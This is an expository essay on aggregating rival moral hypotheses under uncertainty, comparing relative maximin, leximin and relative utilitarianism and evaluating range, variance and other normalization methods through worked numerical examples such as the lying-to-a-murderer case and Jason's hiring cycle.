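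- **Hammond equity for equal maxima:** suppose two outcomes differ only for two people, and the second outcome gives more to the worse-off person and less to the better-off one, without reversing their order. If everyone has the same maximum utility and the rule chooses the first outcome, it must choose the second as well.

Even without Hammond equity, the axioms imply that the rule maximizes some function of the normalized scores (Nakamura's Theorem 2). Scale invariance lets us convert every problem into one with equal maxima, and contraction independence makes the choices in those problems consistent enough to define a ranking. We can then give an outcome the value x if it ties with an outcome that scores x for everyone. An outcome that scores 0.5 for everyone therefore has the value 0.5, but these axioms don't determine the value of C.

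Hammond equity singles out the rule. It makes an outcome scoring 0.41 and 0.42 at least as good as C, so C's value can't exceed 0.42. The same argument with 0.401 and 0.402 lowers the limit to 0.402, and repeating it brings the limit as close to 0.4 as we like. C's value can't be below 0.4, because both of its scores are at least that high. C is therefore worth exactly its lowest score, and the same reasoning applies to every outcome. This is the two-person case of Nakamura's Proposition 1, which derives the relative maximin rule for any number of people.

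His Proposition 3 derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from a similar list. It keeps scale invariance and contraction independence, but requires only that no outcome be better for everyone than the chosen one. It also strengthens anonymity: whenever the feasible set treats people identically, they must all get the same utility. In the running example without lotteries, every option is either no better for either person than (0.5, 1) or no better for either than (1, 0.5). The set of all such outcomes is symmetric, so the rule must select equal scores from it, and the highest available are (0.5, 0.5). Free disposal makes (0.5, 0.5) feasible in the original menu, so contraction independence requires the rule to choose it there too. The stronger anonymity axiom therefore makes the rule throw away 0.1 of B's first score.

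### Adding the scores instead

Relative utilitarianism uses the same normalized scores but adds them. Dhillon and Mertens derive it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change lets the group's preferences depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. Sprumont shows that it satisfies all of his axioms except preference for compromise. An option scoring 0.3 for both people is a compromise between A and D, but its total is 0.6, while A and D each total 1.

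The rules also rank coin tosses differently. If A and D are the only options, relative utilitarianism ranks all lotteries over them equally, because the two people's scores always add up to 1. Sprumont cites Diamond and Sen, who objected to the same feature of classical utilitarianism. They thought a coin toss was better than choosing one of the options outright, because it gives each person a chance to get what he wants. Relative egalitarianism also ranks the toss higher, because it gives both people a score of 0.5, while choosing either option outright gives one of them 0.

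Karni and Weymark (2023), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the sum from axioms. They assume that society's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as each person's does, and that it satisfies the Pareto principle. They also assume that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only she has a preference. By Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights could still differ, so they add an impartiality axiom. If two people have opposite preferences between two lotteries, everyone else is indifferent, and the difference in normalized utility is the same size for both people, society must be indifferent between the lotteries.

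In the running example, compare C with a lottery that gives A with probability 1/8 and B otherwise. The lottery scores 0.65 and 0.4375. Moving from C to the lottery raises the first score by 0.25 and lowers the second by 0.25, so impartiality requires a tie. A weighted sum ranks them equally only if its weights are equal. Maximin ranks the lottery higher because its minimum score is 0.4375, while C's is 0.4.

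This proof assumes that society's ranking satisfies the independence axiom, which conflicts with preference for compromise. A and D tie by symmetry, so by independence a coin toss between them ties with both. The Pareto principle ranks the toss above an option that scores 0.1 for both people, so A and D must also rank above that option. Preference for compromise requires the opposite. Given the shared scale, an agent who accepts the other axioms must choose between independence, which leads to adding, and preference for compromise, which leads to maximin.

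Another drawback of maximin is that it violates Nakamura's separability axiom when there are three or more people. If a third person scores both B and C at 0.3, maximin ranks B and C equally, but under separability a person who is indifferent between two options should not affect their ranking. Leximin satisfies separability but violates continuity. It prefers (0.5, 0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), but reverses that preference if either 0.5 in the first outcome is lowered by any amount.

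| Rule, for three or more people | Hammond equity | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative egalitarianism (leximin) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither derivation shows that normalized utilities measure how much people really gain or lose. Karni and Weymark discuss Sen's objection, which Weymark later formalized, that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't force us to measure her welfare with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, since other functions represent the same ranking. In a later version of the paper, Karni and Weymark (2024) answer that comparing normalized utilities between people is a normative assumption. They accept that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ.

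### A family that contains both rules

Adding and maximin are the two extremes of a larger family. Nakamura characterizes this family by replacing Hammond equity with two axioms that both rules satisfy, again imposed only when everyone has the same maximum. Under the first, if every outcome improves by the same amount for everyone, the rule chooses the improved versions of the outcomes it chose before. Under the second, if the rule chooses two outcomes and a mixture of them is feasible, it must also choose the mixture or something at least as good for everyone.

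In his Theorem 3, each rule that satisfies these axioms corresponds to a set of weights. The rule computes an option's weighted average score for every list of weights in the set, keeps the lowest average, and chooses the option for which this is highest:

**value of an option = the lowest w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … for any weights w in the set**

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the option's normalized scores. The weights in each list add up to 1, and the set of lists must be symmetric, so if it contains the weights 0.7 and 0.3, it also contains 0.3 and 0.7. If the set contains only equal weights, the rule is relative utilitarianism. If it contains all possible weights, the rule is maximin, because the lowest average puts all the weight on the lowest score.

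With two hypotheses, a single number λ between ½ and 1 specifies each rule in the family. An option's value is λ times its lower score plus (1 − λ) times its higher score. In the running example without lotteries, the agent chooses B for every λ. With lotteries, the agent chooses B outright if λ is below 16/31, or about 52%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery if λ is above it. Very slightly unequal weights are therefore enough to produce the full maximin choice.

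Some other members of the family take the average score and subtract θ times the standard deviation. For two hypotheses, θ = 0 gives relative utilitarianism and θ = 1 gives maximin. Values of θ above 1 would violate the Pareto principle. With θ = 2, for example, an option scoring 0.5 under both hypotheses would beat one scoring 0.52 and 0.9, even though the second option is better under both.

### Which axioms survive when the individuals are hypotheses?

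The theorems still hold if we replace each person with a value hypothesis, but the reasons for accepting the axioms change. The Pareto principle is easy to accept, because the agent has no reason to choose an option that is worse than another under every hypothesis. Anonymity is harder to accept, since the agent may believe one hypothesis much more than another.

Scale invariance is easier to defend for hypotheses than for people. Nakamura assumes that people's utilities are comparable, so he needs a reason to rescale them, and he appeals to responsibility. Suppose Ann and Bob divide some capital, and Ann is more productive only because she worked harder with the same talents and opportunities. Nakamura thinks Ann should get more capital than she would if she weren't responsible for her productivity. This argument doesn't apply to moral theories, but the agent doesn't need it because the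 units of her hypotheses are arbitrary. Bargaining theorists since Nash have justified scale invariance on that ground.

Contraction independence needs a small change. Nakamura fixes zero at the status quo, while the agent's zero is the worst value on the menu, which can change when options are removed. The axiom should therefore apply only when removing options leaves each hypothesis's best and worst values unchanged. This version is very close to Sprumont's independence of inessential expansions, and it is still justified mostly by convenience.

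Hammond equity and preference for compromise are the hardest principles to carry over from people to hypotheses. With people, we can justify a large loss to the better-off person by pointing to someone who is worse off and has a stronger claim. But a hypothesis can't be treated unfairly. If the agent chooses A, hypothesis 2 isn't worse off for scoring 0. Lockhart's comparison with ballots doesn't answer this objection, because we count ballots equally out of respect for the voters, and choosing between hypotheses involves no voters.

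The agent could instead appeal to caution and say she wants to avoid an option that is terrible on the correct theory. That would be a good reason to care about the lowest value if she knew how bad each option was on a common scale, but normalized scores don't measure this. Sepielli's (2006) *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* makes the related objection that Lockhart's principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts of rightness at stake.

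A better defense appeals to ignorance. Nakamura notes that his family of rules resembles maxmin expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of choice under uncertainty. If we read the weights as credences, each rule in the family describes an agent who can't settle on one set of credences and judges options by their lowest expected score. An agent who can't rule out any credences uses maximin. She gives priority to the lowest score because, for all she can tell, the hypothesis that assigns it deserves all her confidence.

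Sprumont also describes a rule for a single decision-maker, which Nehring derived in 2000 from axioms about complete ignorance. The decision-maker has no idea which state of the world is actual, so she firmly prefers one act to another only if it turns out better in every state. Nehring associates a fictitious decision-maker with each extreme belief about the states, normalizes their utilities from 0 to 1, and selects the undominated mixture of acts that gives them all the same score. The model has no real people with competing interests, so fairness plays no role. However, it uses one ordering of consequences, while value hypotheses disagree about the ordering. To use Nehring's result, the agent would have to treat "hypothesis 1 is right" as a state and show that his axioms still make sense.

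Both versions of this defense require real ignorance, and an agent who is 99% sure of hypothesis 1 isn't ignorant in the relevant sense. For her, the case for adding seems stronger than it is for a society. Diamond and Sen preferred a coin toss because it gives each person a chance, but a hypothesis can't benefit from a chance. If she tosses a coin between A and D, gets A, and applies maximin again, she will prefer another toss to carrying out A. A group could justify stopping on the grounds that everyone has already had a fair chance, but an agent choosing between hypotheses can't give that reason.

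## Does an equal range give each hypothesis an equal say?

Lockhart defended his principle by comparing theories to voters who each get one ballot. The comparison implies that theories with equal ranges have equal influence over what the agent does. We can't tell from the axioms in the previous section whether that is true, because none of them is about influence.

### Why the best and the worst options?

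Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary because it could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one, instead of the gap between the best and the worst. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about the zero-one rule in 1970. He described a scale on which a person's worst option gets 0 and her utilities for all the options add up to 1, which he thought was just as symmetric between people. If everyone ranks the same number of options, Sen's scale equalizes the gap between the average option and the worst.

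*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* adds three more methods: equalizing the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), the mean difference (the average gap between two options), or the average distance from the median. The table applies all six methods to the running example. Its last column gives the choice of an agent who has equal credence in the two hypotheses and adds up the rescaled values.

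| What the agent equalizes | Size under hypothesis 1 | Size under hypothesis 2 | Units of hypothesis 2 per unit of hypothesis 1 | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 80 | 8.00 | B |
| Mean to best | 5 | 36.25 | 7.25 | C |
| Worst to mean | 5 | 43.75 | 8.75 | B |
| Standard deviation (square root of variance) | 3.61 | 29.02 | 8.05 | B |
| Mean difference | 5.33 | 42.5 | 7.97 | B |
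| Average distance from the median | 3 | 23.75 | 7.92 | B |

The exchange rates are close because both hypotheses spread the options fairly evenly. The mean-to-best method still chooses C, because C ranks above B when the rate is below 7.5.

Maximin also needs a zero, which range normalization puts at the worst option. The natural zero for the variance and mean-to-best methods is the mean, and maximin still picks B under both methods when that zero is used. So Sepielli's objection makes little difference for this menu, but it matters a great deal when the hypotheses have different shapes.

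### What an equal say would be

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think there is a principled way to choose among these methods. Under their principle of equal say, theories with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over the agent's decisions.

They illustrate it with average and total utilitarianism. Suppose the agent assumes the two theories agree about worlds containing one person. In a world of eight billion people, raising one person's wellbeing by one unit is then worth 1 on the total view and one eight-billionth on the average view. Total utilitarianism will decide almost every question about population size, even if the agent thinks it much less likely to be true. If the agent instead assumes the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will decide almost everything.

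In a second example, an agent is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If she assumes the two views agree about the value of a life, she should never lie, even to save billions of people.

The objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory applies here too. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree about whether equal say tells us anything about how theories really compare. *Moral Uncertainty* relies on equal say only where there is no fact about how theories compare. The agent has to pick some scale to act, and she shouldn't pick one that settles nearly every question in favor of one theory before she has looked at the options. This argument is better than Lockhart's because it concerns the agent's neutrality and doesn't treat theories as if they had rights.

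### Equal distance from indifference

If a theory assigns every option the same value, it can't affect which option has the highest expected value. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore propose to measure a theory's influence by its distance from indifference. They treat a theory's values for n options as a point in n-dimensional space and measure its distance to the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal. They then normalize the theories by rescaling them until these distances match.

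The result depends on how we measure distance. Hypothesis 1 values the options at 10, 6, 4 and 0. If distance is the largest difference on any one option, the nearest indifferent theory values every option at 5, halfway between the best and the worst, and the distance is 5. For hypothesis 2, the nearest indifferent theory values every option at 60, and the distance is 40. In general, this distance is half the range, so hypotheses at equal distances have equal ranges.

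Euclidean distance squares the deviations, adds them up and takes the square root. The nearest indifferent theory then gives every option the mean value. The distance is √52 (7.2) for hypothesis 1 and √3368.75 (58.0) for hypothesis 2. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. If we add up the absolute deviations instead, the distance is proportional to the average distance from the median.

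*Moral Uncertainty* presents only the Euclidean version and concludes that variance is the unique answer. The article prefers Euclidean distance because that measure treats all directions in the space alike, but grants that it isn't obviously the right one. The argument does exclude the mean-to-best and worst-to-mean methods, since neither corresponds to a natural distance.

Range normalization survives this argument only if a theory's distance from indifference is measured by its largest single deviation. That measure fits poorly with the idea behind the argument, which the article introduces by saying that a theory that gives only one option a nonzero value gains influence if it gives a second option a nonzero value too. Under this measure, a theory that values one option at 1 and ninety-nine at 0 is exactly as far from indifference as a theory that values fifty at 1 and fifty at 0.

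The argument also assumes that the agent adds up the hypotheses' scores. Maximin uses only the lowest score each option receives, so a nearly indifferent hypothesis can have almost complete control if its scores are low and no influence if they are high. A hypothesis's distance from indifference therefore doesn't measure its influence under maximin.

### Equal voting power

The other formal argument borrows from voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord apply it to theories by asking what happens when the agent slightly raises her credence in one theory, starting from complete ignorance about how the rest of her credence is divided.

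If a theory T prefers option X to option Y, adding a small credence p in T shifts the comparison toward X by about p times the gap T puts between them. This reverses the order only if the other theories favored Y by less than that amount. When p is small, the chance of a reversal is therefore proportional to T's gap. Summing over all pairs of options gives T's total chance of changing the decision, which is proportional to its mean difference.

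But if the choice between X and Y hardly matters under a theory, reversing that choice produces little gain under that theory. If we multiply the chance of a reversal by the size of the gain, each gap is squared. Under hypothesis 1, the gap between A and D is 2.5 times the gap between A and B, so it contributes 6.25 times as much. The sum of squared gaps is proportional to the variance. The proof also requires the agent to measure the gain on the same scale she uses to choose. The authors prefer this version, and since variance is the only method that both of their arguments can support, they tentatively conclude that it is the best.

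Neither version of the argument supports range normalization or applies to maximin. Maximin ignores credences, so every hypothesis on the agent's list has a voting power of zero.

Variance normalization has its own problem. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) raises it against several methods that avoid comparing theories directly. Suppose an agent splits her credence evenly between two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory the argument favors and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both.

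If she rescales each choice separately, by range or by variance, both theories put the same gap between the two options. She therefore follows the theory with 60% and takes the risky option. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favor it, so her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. Always taking the safe option is worth 4, so her plan is worse on both theories. Maximin permits this plan but doesn't require it, because each option has a lowest score of 0.

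### Two classes and a few outliers

The case against equal ranges is easiest to see with two kinds of theory. A two-class theory, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call "Bipolar", puts nearly all options at one of two levels. An example is a view on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and options within each class differ little. An outlier theory treats most options as roughly equal but a few as extremely good or bad. Utilitarianism with very high and very low bounds on value might be an example.

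Suppose there are 100 options. The two-class theory permits 50, which score 1, and forbids 50, which score 0. The outlier theory gives one superb option a score of 1, one terrible option a score of 0, and the other 98 a score of 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the two-class theory and only 0.07 for the outlier theory. Compared with equalizing ranges, equalizing variance gives each unit of the outlier theory about seven times as much weight relative to the two-class theory's. The factor is 25 for equalizing the mean difference and 50 for equalizing the average distance from the median.

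Suppose the superb option is one of the forbidden ones, and the agent has equal credence in the two theories. With equal ranges, the superb option's scores add up to 0 + 1 = 1, while an ordinary permitted option gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The agent passes up the superb option even though the outlier theory assigns almost no other differences in value. With equal variances, the superb option gets about 7.1 and the ordinary permitted one 4.5, so she chooses the superb option. The two-class theory still settles any choice between ordinary permitted and forbidden options, which the outlier theory values equally, so influence is divided more evenly than with equal ranges.

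Maximin sides with the two-class theory. The superb option's lowest score is 0, and any ordinary permitted option's is 0.5.

### Lying to a murderer

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord illustrate the objection with a case about lying. A murderer is at Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying to him. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always absolutely wrong, and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value can't rise above that of ten billion happy lives or fall below that of ten billion lives of agony. She measures each theory's range over every conceivable option.

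Suppose her family has four members, a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, and lying leads to an outcome halfway between the two bounds. The utilitarian range is then twenty billion lives wide, so her family's deaths lower the utilitarian score by 4 in 20 billion, or 0.0000000002.

| Option | Absolutist score | Utilitarian score | Expected score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
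| Lie | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Refuse to lie | 1 | just under 0.5 | 0.505 | just under 0.5 |

An agent who maximizes expected score should refuse. She should still refuse if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%, which the authors call "incredible". With these numbers, lying has the higher expected score only if that credence is below about 0.00000002%. If the credence stays at 1%, the lie would have to save about 200 million people to score higher than refusing.

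Maximin removes even these thresholds. It forbids the lie at any positive credence in the absolutist theory, however many people the lie would save, as long as refusing scores above 0 under utilitarianism. If refusing would lead to ten billion lives of agony, both options have a lowest score of 0 and tie under maximin. Leximin then breaks the tie in favor of refusing, because refusing scores 1 under absolutism and lying can't score higher than that under utilitarianism. A two-class hypothesis therefore has something close to a veto over every option in its lower class.

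Variance normalization would help Sophie only if she also gave up maximin. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all conceivable options, which puts lying two standard deviations below refusing. If Sophie maximizes expected value, she should lie when the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is less than about 200 lives. That standard deviation depends on how much weight she gives to options that affect millions of people, and the authors don't work it out for her case. If she uses maximin and sets each theory's zero at its mean, lying has a worst-case score of −1 and refusing has one of about 0, so she still refuses. She may lie only when refusing is more than one standard deviation below the utilitarian average.

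The veto depends on the absolutist theory giving every lie the lowest possible score. Suppose it instead ranks wrongs by severity and gives the lie to the murderer 0.9, with torture and murder further down. Each option's lowest score then comes from utilitarianism, which gives lying 0.5 and refusing just under 0.5. Maximin therefore favors lying, even if Sophie is 99% sure that lying is wrong. Which theory determines the choice depends only on whether the lie's absolutist score is below or above 0.5.

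It is hard to argue that equal ranges give hypotheses equal influence. Range normalization fixes the two ends of each hypothesis's scale, but the hypothesis's influence also depends on where the options in between fall on that scale.

### Duplicates and irrelevant distinctions

Armstrong worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he emphasizes different properties. He asks whether a normalization stays the same when the agent redescribes her situation in ways that shouldn't matter. He calls range normalization the "dumbest" method, but it is the only one of the five he compares that passes all his tests.

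| Method | Same scale for a hypothesis and its reverse | Unaffected by duplicated options | Unaffected by irrelevant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean to best | No | No | Yes |
| Worst to mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |

The test in the first column reverses a hypothesis by multiplying all its values by −1. If a hypothesis scores 99 options at 1 and one disastrous option at 0, the gap from the mean to the best is 0.01. The reversed hypothesis has 99 options at the bottom and one at the top, so its gap is 0.99. Equalizing these gaps makes the hypothesis with the rare disaster count 99 times as much as the reversed one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the mean-to-best method for the same reason.

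Duplicate options can distort the choice more. In the running example, an agent who uses the mean-to-best method and adds up the results chooses C. If the menu lists A twice, the exchange rate rises from 7.25 to 11.25 and she chooses A. If it lists D twice instead, the rate falls to 4.83 and she chooses D. Duplicates don't affect range normalization because they don't change the best or worst value.

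Variance normalization is less sensitive when the agent adds scores, and B remains the choice in both cases. But maximin also depends on where zero is set. If D appears twice and the agent measures each hypothesis in standard deviations from its mean, the mean under hypothesis 1 falls from 5 to 4. That raises C's score under hypothesis 1 to 0, while B's score under hypothesis 2 falls to −0.37. Maximin then switches from B to C.

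MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that the agent should give each option a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If someone splits D into two versions, the versions share D's weight, and the mean and variance stay the same. With weights, variance can also be used for some theories that have no range. On total utilitarianism, adding happy people always makes the world better, so there is no best conceivable option. The weighted variance can still be finite if extreme values have small enough weights.

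This works, but the agent has to find the weights. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest using her fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she assigns to different options before she has learned anything. They admit that some philosophers regard this prior as a brute psychological fact about her. If those philosophers are right, the scale on which she compares moral theories depends on that fact. Range normalization needs no weights, provided every hypothesis has a best and a worst option.

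Armstrong considers the failure in the last column a "big worry". Suppose an agent will face one of two situations with equal probability. Each offers two options, and whenever a hypothesis ranks one above the other, the difference in value is 1. In situation X, the two hypotheses disagree about which option is better. In situation Y, only hypothesis 2 ranks one option above the other. The agent chooses a policy, which specifies what she will do in each situation.

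Now suppose she notices that in situation Y a document will be in either red or blue ink, with equal probability. The color has no value under any hypothesis, but she has more policies than before, because she could choose one option if the ink is red and the other if it is blue. Hypothesis 2's range over policies is still 1, since ½ + ¼ + ¼ equals ½ + ½. Its variance falls from 1/8 to 3/32, because a random policy often does well for one color and badly for the other. Equalizing variance then makes hypothesis 2 count about 15% more. An agent with 43% credence in hypothesis 1 would side with it in situation X before noticing the ink, and with hypothesis 2 afterward.

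An agent who uses variance therefore can't safely leave irrelevant details out of her description of the world. Range normalization avoids this problem, which is a serious practical advantage. The advantage carries over to maximin because leaving out those details doesn't change a policy's normalized scores. However, Armstrong's tests only cover consistency between descriptions, so a method can pass all of them and still give Sophie's absolutist theory a veto.

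Normalizing by variance also has a practical advantage, which a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out. When there are too many policies to list, the agent can estimate the variance from a random sample, but the sample may easily miss the best and worst policies, which set the range. Armstrong also credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that, under certain conditions, normalizing by variance gives people less incentive to misreport their preferences. This matters in elections but not here, because value hypotheses are not voters who choose what to report.

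### What would you pay to take control?

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets most of these methods in the same way. Suppose someone is certain of one hypothesis and can give up some utility, as measured by that hypothesis, to replace one way of making the decision with another. The most she would give up becomes the unit for that hypothesis.

| Method | What she pays for |
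|---|---|
| Range | Taking the decision away from a nemesis who would choose her worst option |
| Mean to best | Taking the decision away from a random process |
| Worst to mean | Replacing the nemesis with a random process |
| Mean difference | Getting the better of two randomly drawn options instead of the worse |

In the running example, someone certain of hypothesis 1 would sacrifice up to 10 units to take the decision from a nemesis who would choose D, while someone certain of hypothesis 2 would sacrifice up to 80 to avoid A. Range normalization treats these sacrifices as equal. Variance doesn't fit this scheme because it uses squared utilities.

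This interpretation clarifies range normalization but makes it harder to motivate. An agent choosing between value hypotheses usually has no nemesis, so it isn't clear why she should measure each hypothesis by the value of escaping one. Armstrong finds the mean-to-best method more natural, because an agent's job is to do better than chance. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he says he still finds this intuition good but concedes that "random policy" isn't well defined. The definition matters because listing D twice makes a random choice more likely to land on it.

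Another reader of Armstrong's original post proposed setting the value of one dollar equal for every theory, so that remote possibilities wouldn't determine what the agent does. Armstrong objected that this depends only on how a utility function behaves near the status quo. He added that the worst case in his version is the worst expected result of any policy the agent could follow, which is less extreme than the worst thing that could happen. In that version, Sophie's range wouldn't include ten billion lives of agony unless she had a policy that would produce them.

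The reader then found a more serious flaw in the dollar proposal. If a theory has diminishing returns, the less the agent spends on it, the more another dollar is worth under that theory. Rescaling the theory to give that dollar a fixed value shrinks all its other values, so the agent spends still less on it, until she spends nothing.

Armstrong's main worry about range normalization is that counting the worst outcome seems to invite extortion. Suppose an outsider threatens to do something terrible by the standards of hypothesis 2 unless the agent meets a demand. Refusing the demand is now the worst option under hypothesis 2, so it scores 0. The best option still scores 1 under that hypothesis, but every option in between scores higher than before. Hypothesis 2 is then less likely to supply an option's lowest score, so maximin's choice depends more on hypothesis 1. An outsider who wants the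 agent to favor hypothesis 1 could therefore benefit from the threat even if the agent would never have refused the demand.

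## Why can an option nobody chooses change the verdict?

The threat at the end of the previous section works by adding an option the agent never takes. An attractive option can have the same kind of effect. Suppose the agent can't use lotteries and gains a fifth option, E, worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 180 under hypothesis 2. The range under hypothesis 2 grows from 80 to 160, which halves the other options' scores under that hypothesis but leaves their scores under hypothesis 1 unchanged.

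| Option | Score under hypothesis 1 | Score under hypothesis 2 without E | Lowest score without E | Score under hypothesis 2 with E | Lowest score with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.34 | **0.34** |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 0 | – | – | 1 | 0 |

The agent now chooses C instead of B, even though the values of B and C haven't changed under either hypothesis. It doesn't choose E, because E's lowest score is 0.

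A rule is menu-dependent if adding or removing other options can change its choice between two options. Range-normalized maximin violates contraction independence, the principle that if an agent chooses an option from a large menu, she should also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. An agent who follows the rule chooses C from the five options but goes back to B when E is removed, even though C is still available.

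Contraction independence is one of the axioms behind Nash's bargaining solution, where economists call it independence of irrelevant alternatives. As Rachmilevitch states it, the axiom applies only if the disagreement point is the same in both problems. That condition holds here, because the worst values, which serve as the disagreement point, are 0 and 20 with or without E. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains over the worst values, so it picks B from both menus. The product is 6 × 40 = 240 for B, 4 × 55 = 220 for C, and 0 for the rest.

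E would change the maximin choice at any value above 120 under hypothesis 2, not only at 180. If the agent can use lotteries, the change is gradual but still happens. For example, if she gains an option worth 0 and 104 under the two hypotheses instead of E, the chance of B in her best lottery falls from 74% to 67%, even though she gives the new option no probability.

An option nobody chooses can change the verdict only if it sets the best or worst value under some hypothesis. Adding exact duplicates of existing options therefore never changes the verdict. Neither does adding or removing D when E is on the menu. But removing A from the original menu makes B the worst option under hypothesis 2, where it then scores 0, so the agent switches to C.

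| Menu | Choice without lotteries |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B |
| A, B, C, D, E | C |
| B, C, D | C |
| A, B, C | B |

The sizes of the values do not affect the verdict on the last two menus. When two hypotheses rank three options in opposite orders, each outer option scores 0 under one of them, while the middle option scores above 0 under both. The middle option therefore wins even if it is only slightly better than the worst option under each hypothesis.

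### Two options and two hypotheses

With only two options, range normalization gives each hypothesis's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0. If two hypotheses disagree, each option scores 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so maximin ties them. Leximin ties them too, because their second-lowest scores are both 1.

The tie doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose the agent can choose A, worth 10 under hypothesis 1 and 20 under hypothesis 2, or an alternative worth 9.99 and 100. If B, C and D are also available, the alternative scores 0.999 and 1 and wins easily. Without them, it ties with A, because the loss of 0.01 under hypothesis 1 is now that hypothesis's whole range and counts as much as the gain of 80 under hypothesis 2.

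*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* raises this problem for all "narrow" normalization methods, which rescale theories within each decision. Whether to lie might matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian, and narrow methods can't represent that difference.

If the agent can use lotteries, she should toss a fair coin over every two-option disagreement, because the toss scores ½ under both hypotheses. Over a series of decisions, this can make both hypotheses worse off. Suppose she faces two independent decisions:

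| Decision | Value under hypothesis 1 of doing what it favors | Value under hypothesis 2 of doing what it favors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 |
| Second | 9 | 1 |

Each hypothesis gives 0 to the option it opposes. Tossing a coin both times is worth 5 under each hypothesis, while following hypothesis 2 in the first decision and hypothesis 1 in the second is worth 9 under each. Tarsney reports that Sepielli made this kind of objection to Lockhart's principle. Because the exchange rate between theories changes from one decision to the next, an agent can knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than another on every theory she gives any credence.

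### Three hypotheses and majority rule

With three hypotheses, leximin can break the tie between two options. Suppose two hypotheses prefer the first option and one prefers the second. The first option's scores, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1 and 1, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. The lowest scores tie, and the first option wins on the second-lowest. On any two-option menu, the option with fewer zeros wins, so leximin is majority rule among the hypotheses.

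Majority rule can go around in a circle. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a sales manager named Jason has to hire one of three applicants, A, B and C (they have nothing to do with the options in the running example). A is a single mother who has nowhere else to work. B graduated recently and has an impressive CV. C is a young Black man who grew up poor but could find a job elsewhere. Jason divides his credence among three views:

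| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of virtue theory | 30% | A > B > C |
| A form of non-consequentialism | 30% | B > C > A |
| A form of consequentialism | 40% | C > A > B |

When only two applicants are available, leximin picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and two of the three views agree with each choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Jason should hire C. The three rankings are rotations of one another, so the ranking with the most credence should win. Leximin ignores credences, so it can't favor C on this basis.

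When all three applicants are available, each is last on one view and first on another, so leximin selects the applicant with the highest middle score. Suppose A scores 0.8 on consequentialism, and B and C each score 0.5 on the view that ranks them second. Leximin then selects A. If B withdraws, leximin selects C instead, even though B would not have been hired anyway.

Lotteries remove the cycle, because a fair coin toss between two applicants scores ½ on every view and so beats hiring either one outright. But the agent would toss the same coin if ninety-nine views favored one applicant and only one favored the other. Any lottery that gives the popular applicant more than an even chance scores below ½ on the dissenting view, and maximin ranks each lottery by its lowest score.

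Without lotteries, the result depends on how the agent counts hypotheses. Suppose she is 90% sure of utilitarianism and divides the rest of her credence among three versions of prioritarianism, which differ in how much priority they give to the worse off. On any pair of options where the three versions agree and utilitarianism disagrees, they win three to one. Gustafsson suggests treating two views as the same theory only if the agent is certain she will never face a decision in which they disagree. He proposes this for a different rule, My Favourite Theory, under which she follows the theory she finds most credible. Under leximin, the same principle would give prioritarianism three votes.

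Someone could also try to exploit the cycle. Suppose Jason has provisionally hired A and is offered a switch to C, then to B, then back to A, each for a small fee. If the fees are too small to change any view's ranking and he treats each offer as a separate decision, he accepts all three. He ends up with A again, but poorer. Philosophers call this a value pump, and they disagree about what it proves. Gustafsson reports that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord question such arguments and cite a reply by Ahmed based on self-regulation. Gustafsson thinks a very minimal form of backward induction, meaning reasoning back from the last choice to the first, defeats that reply.

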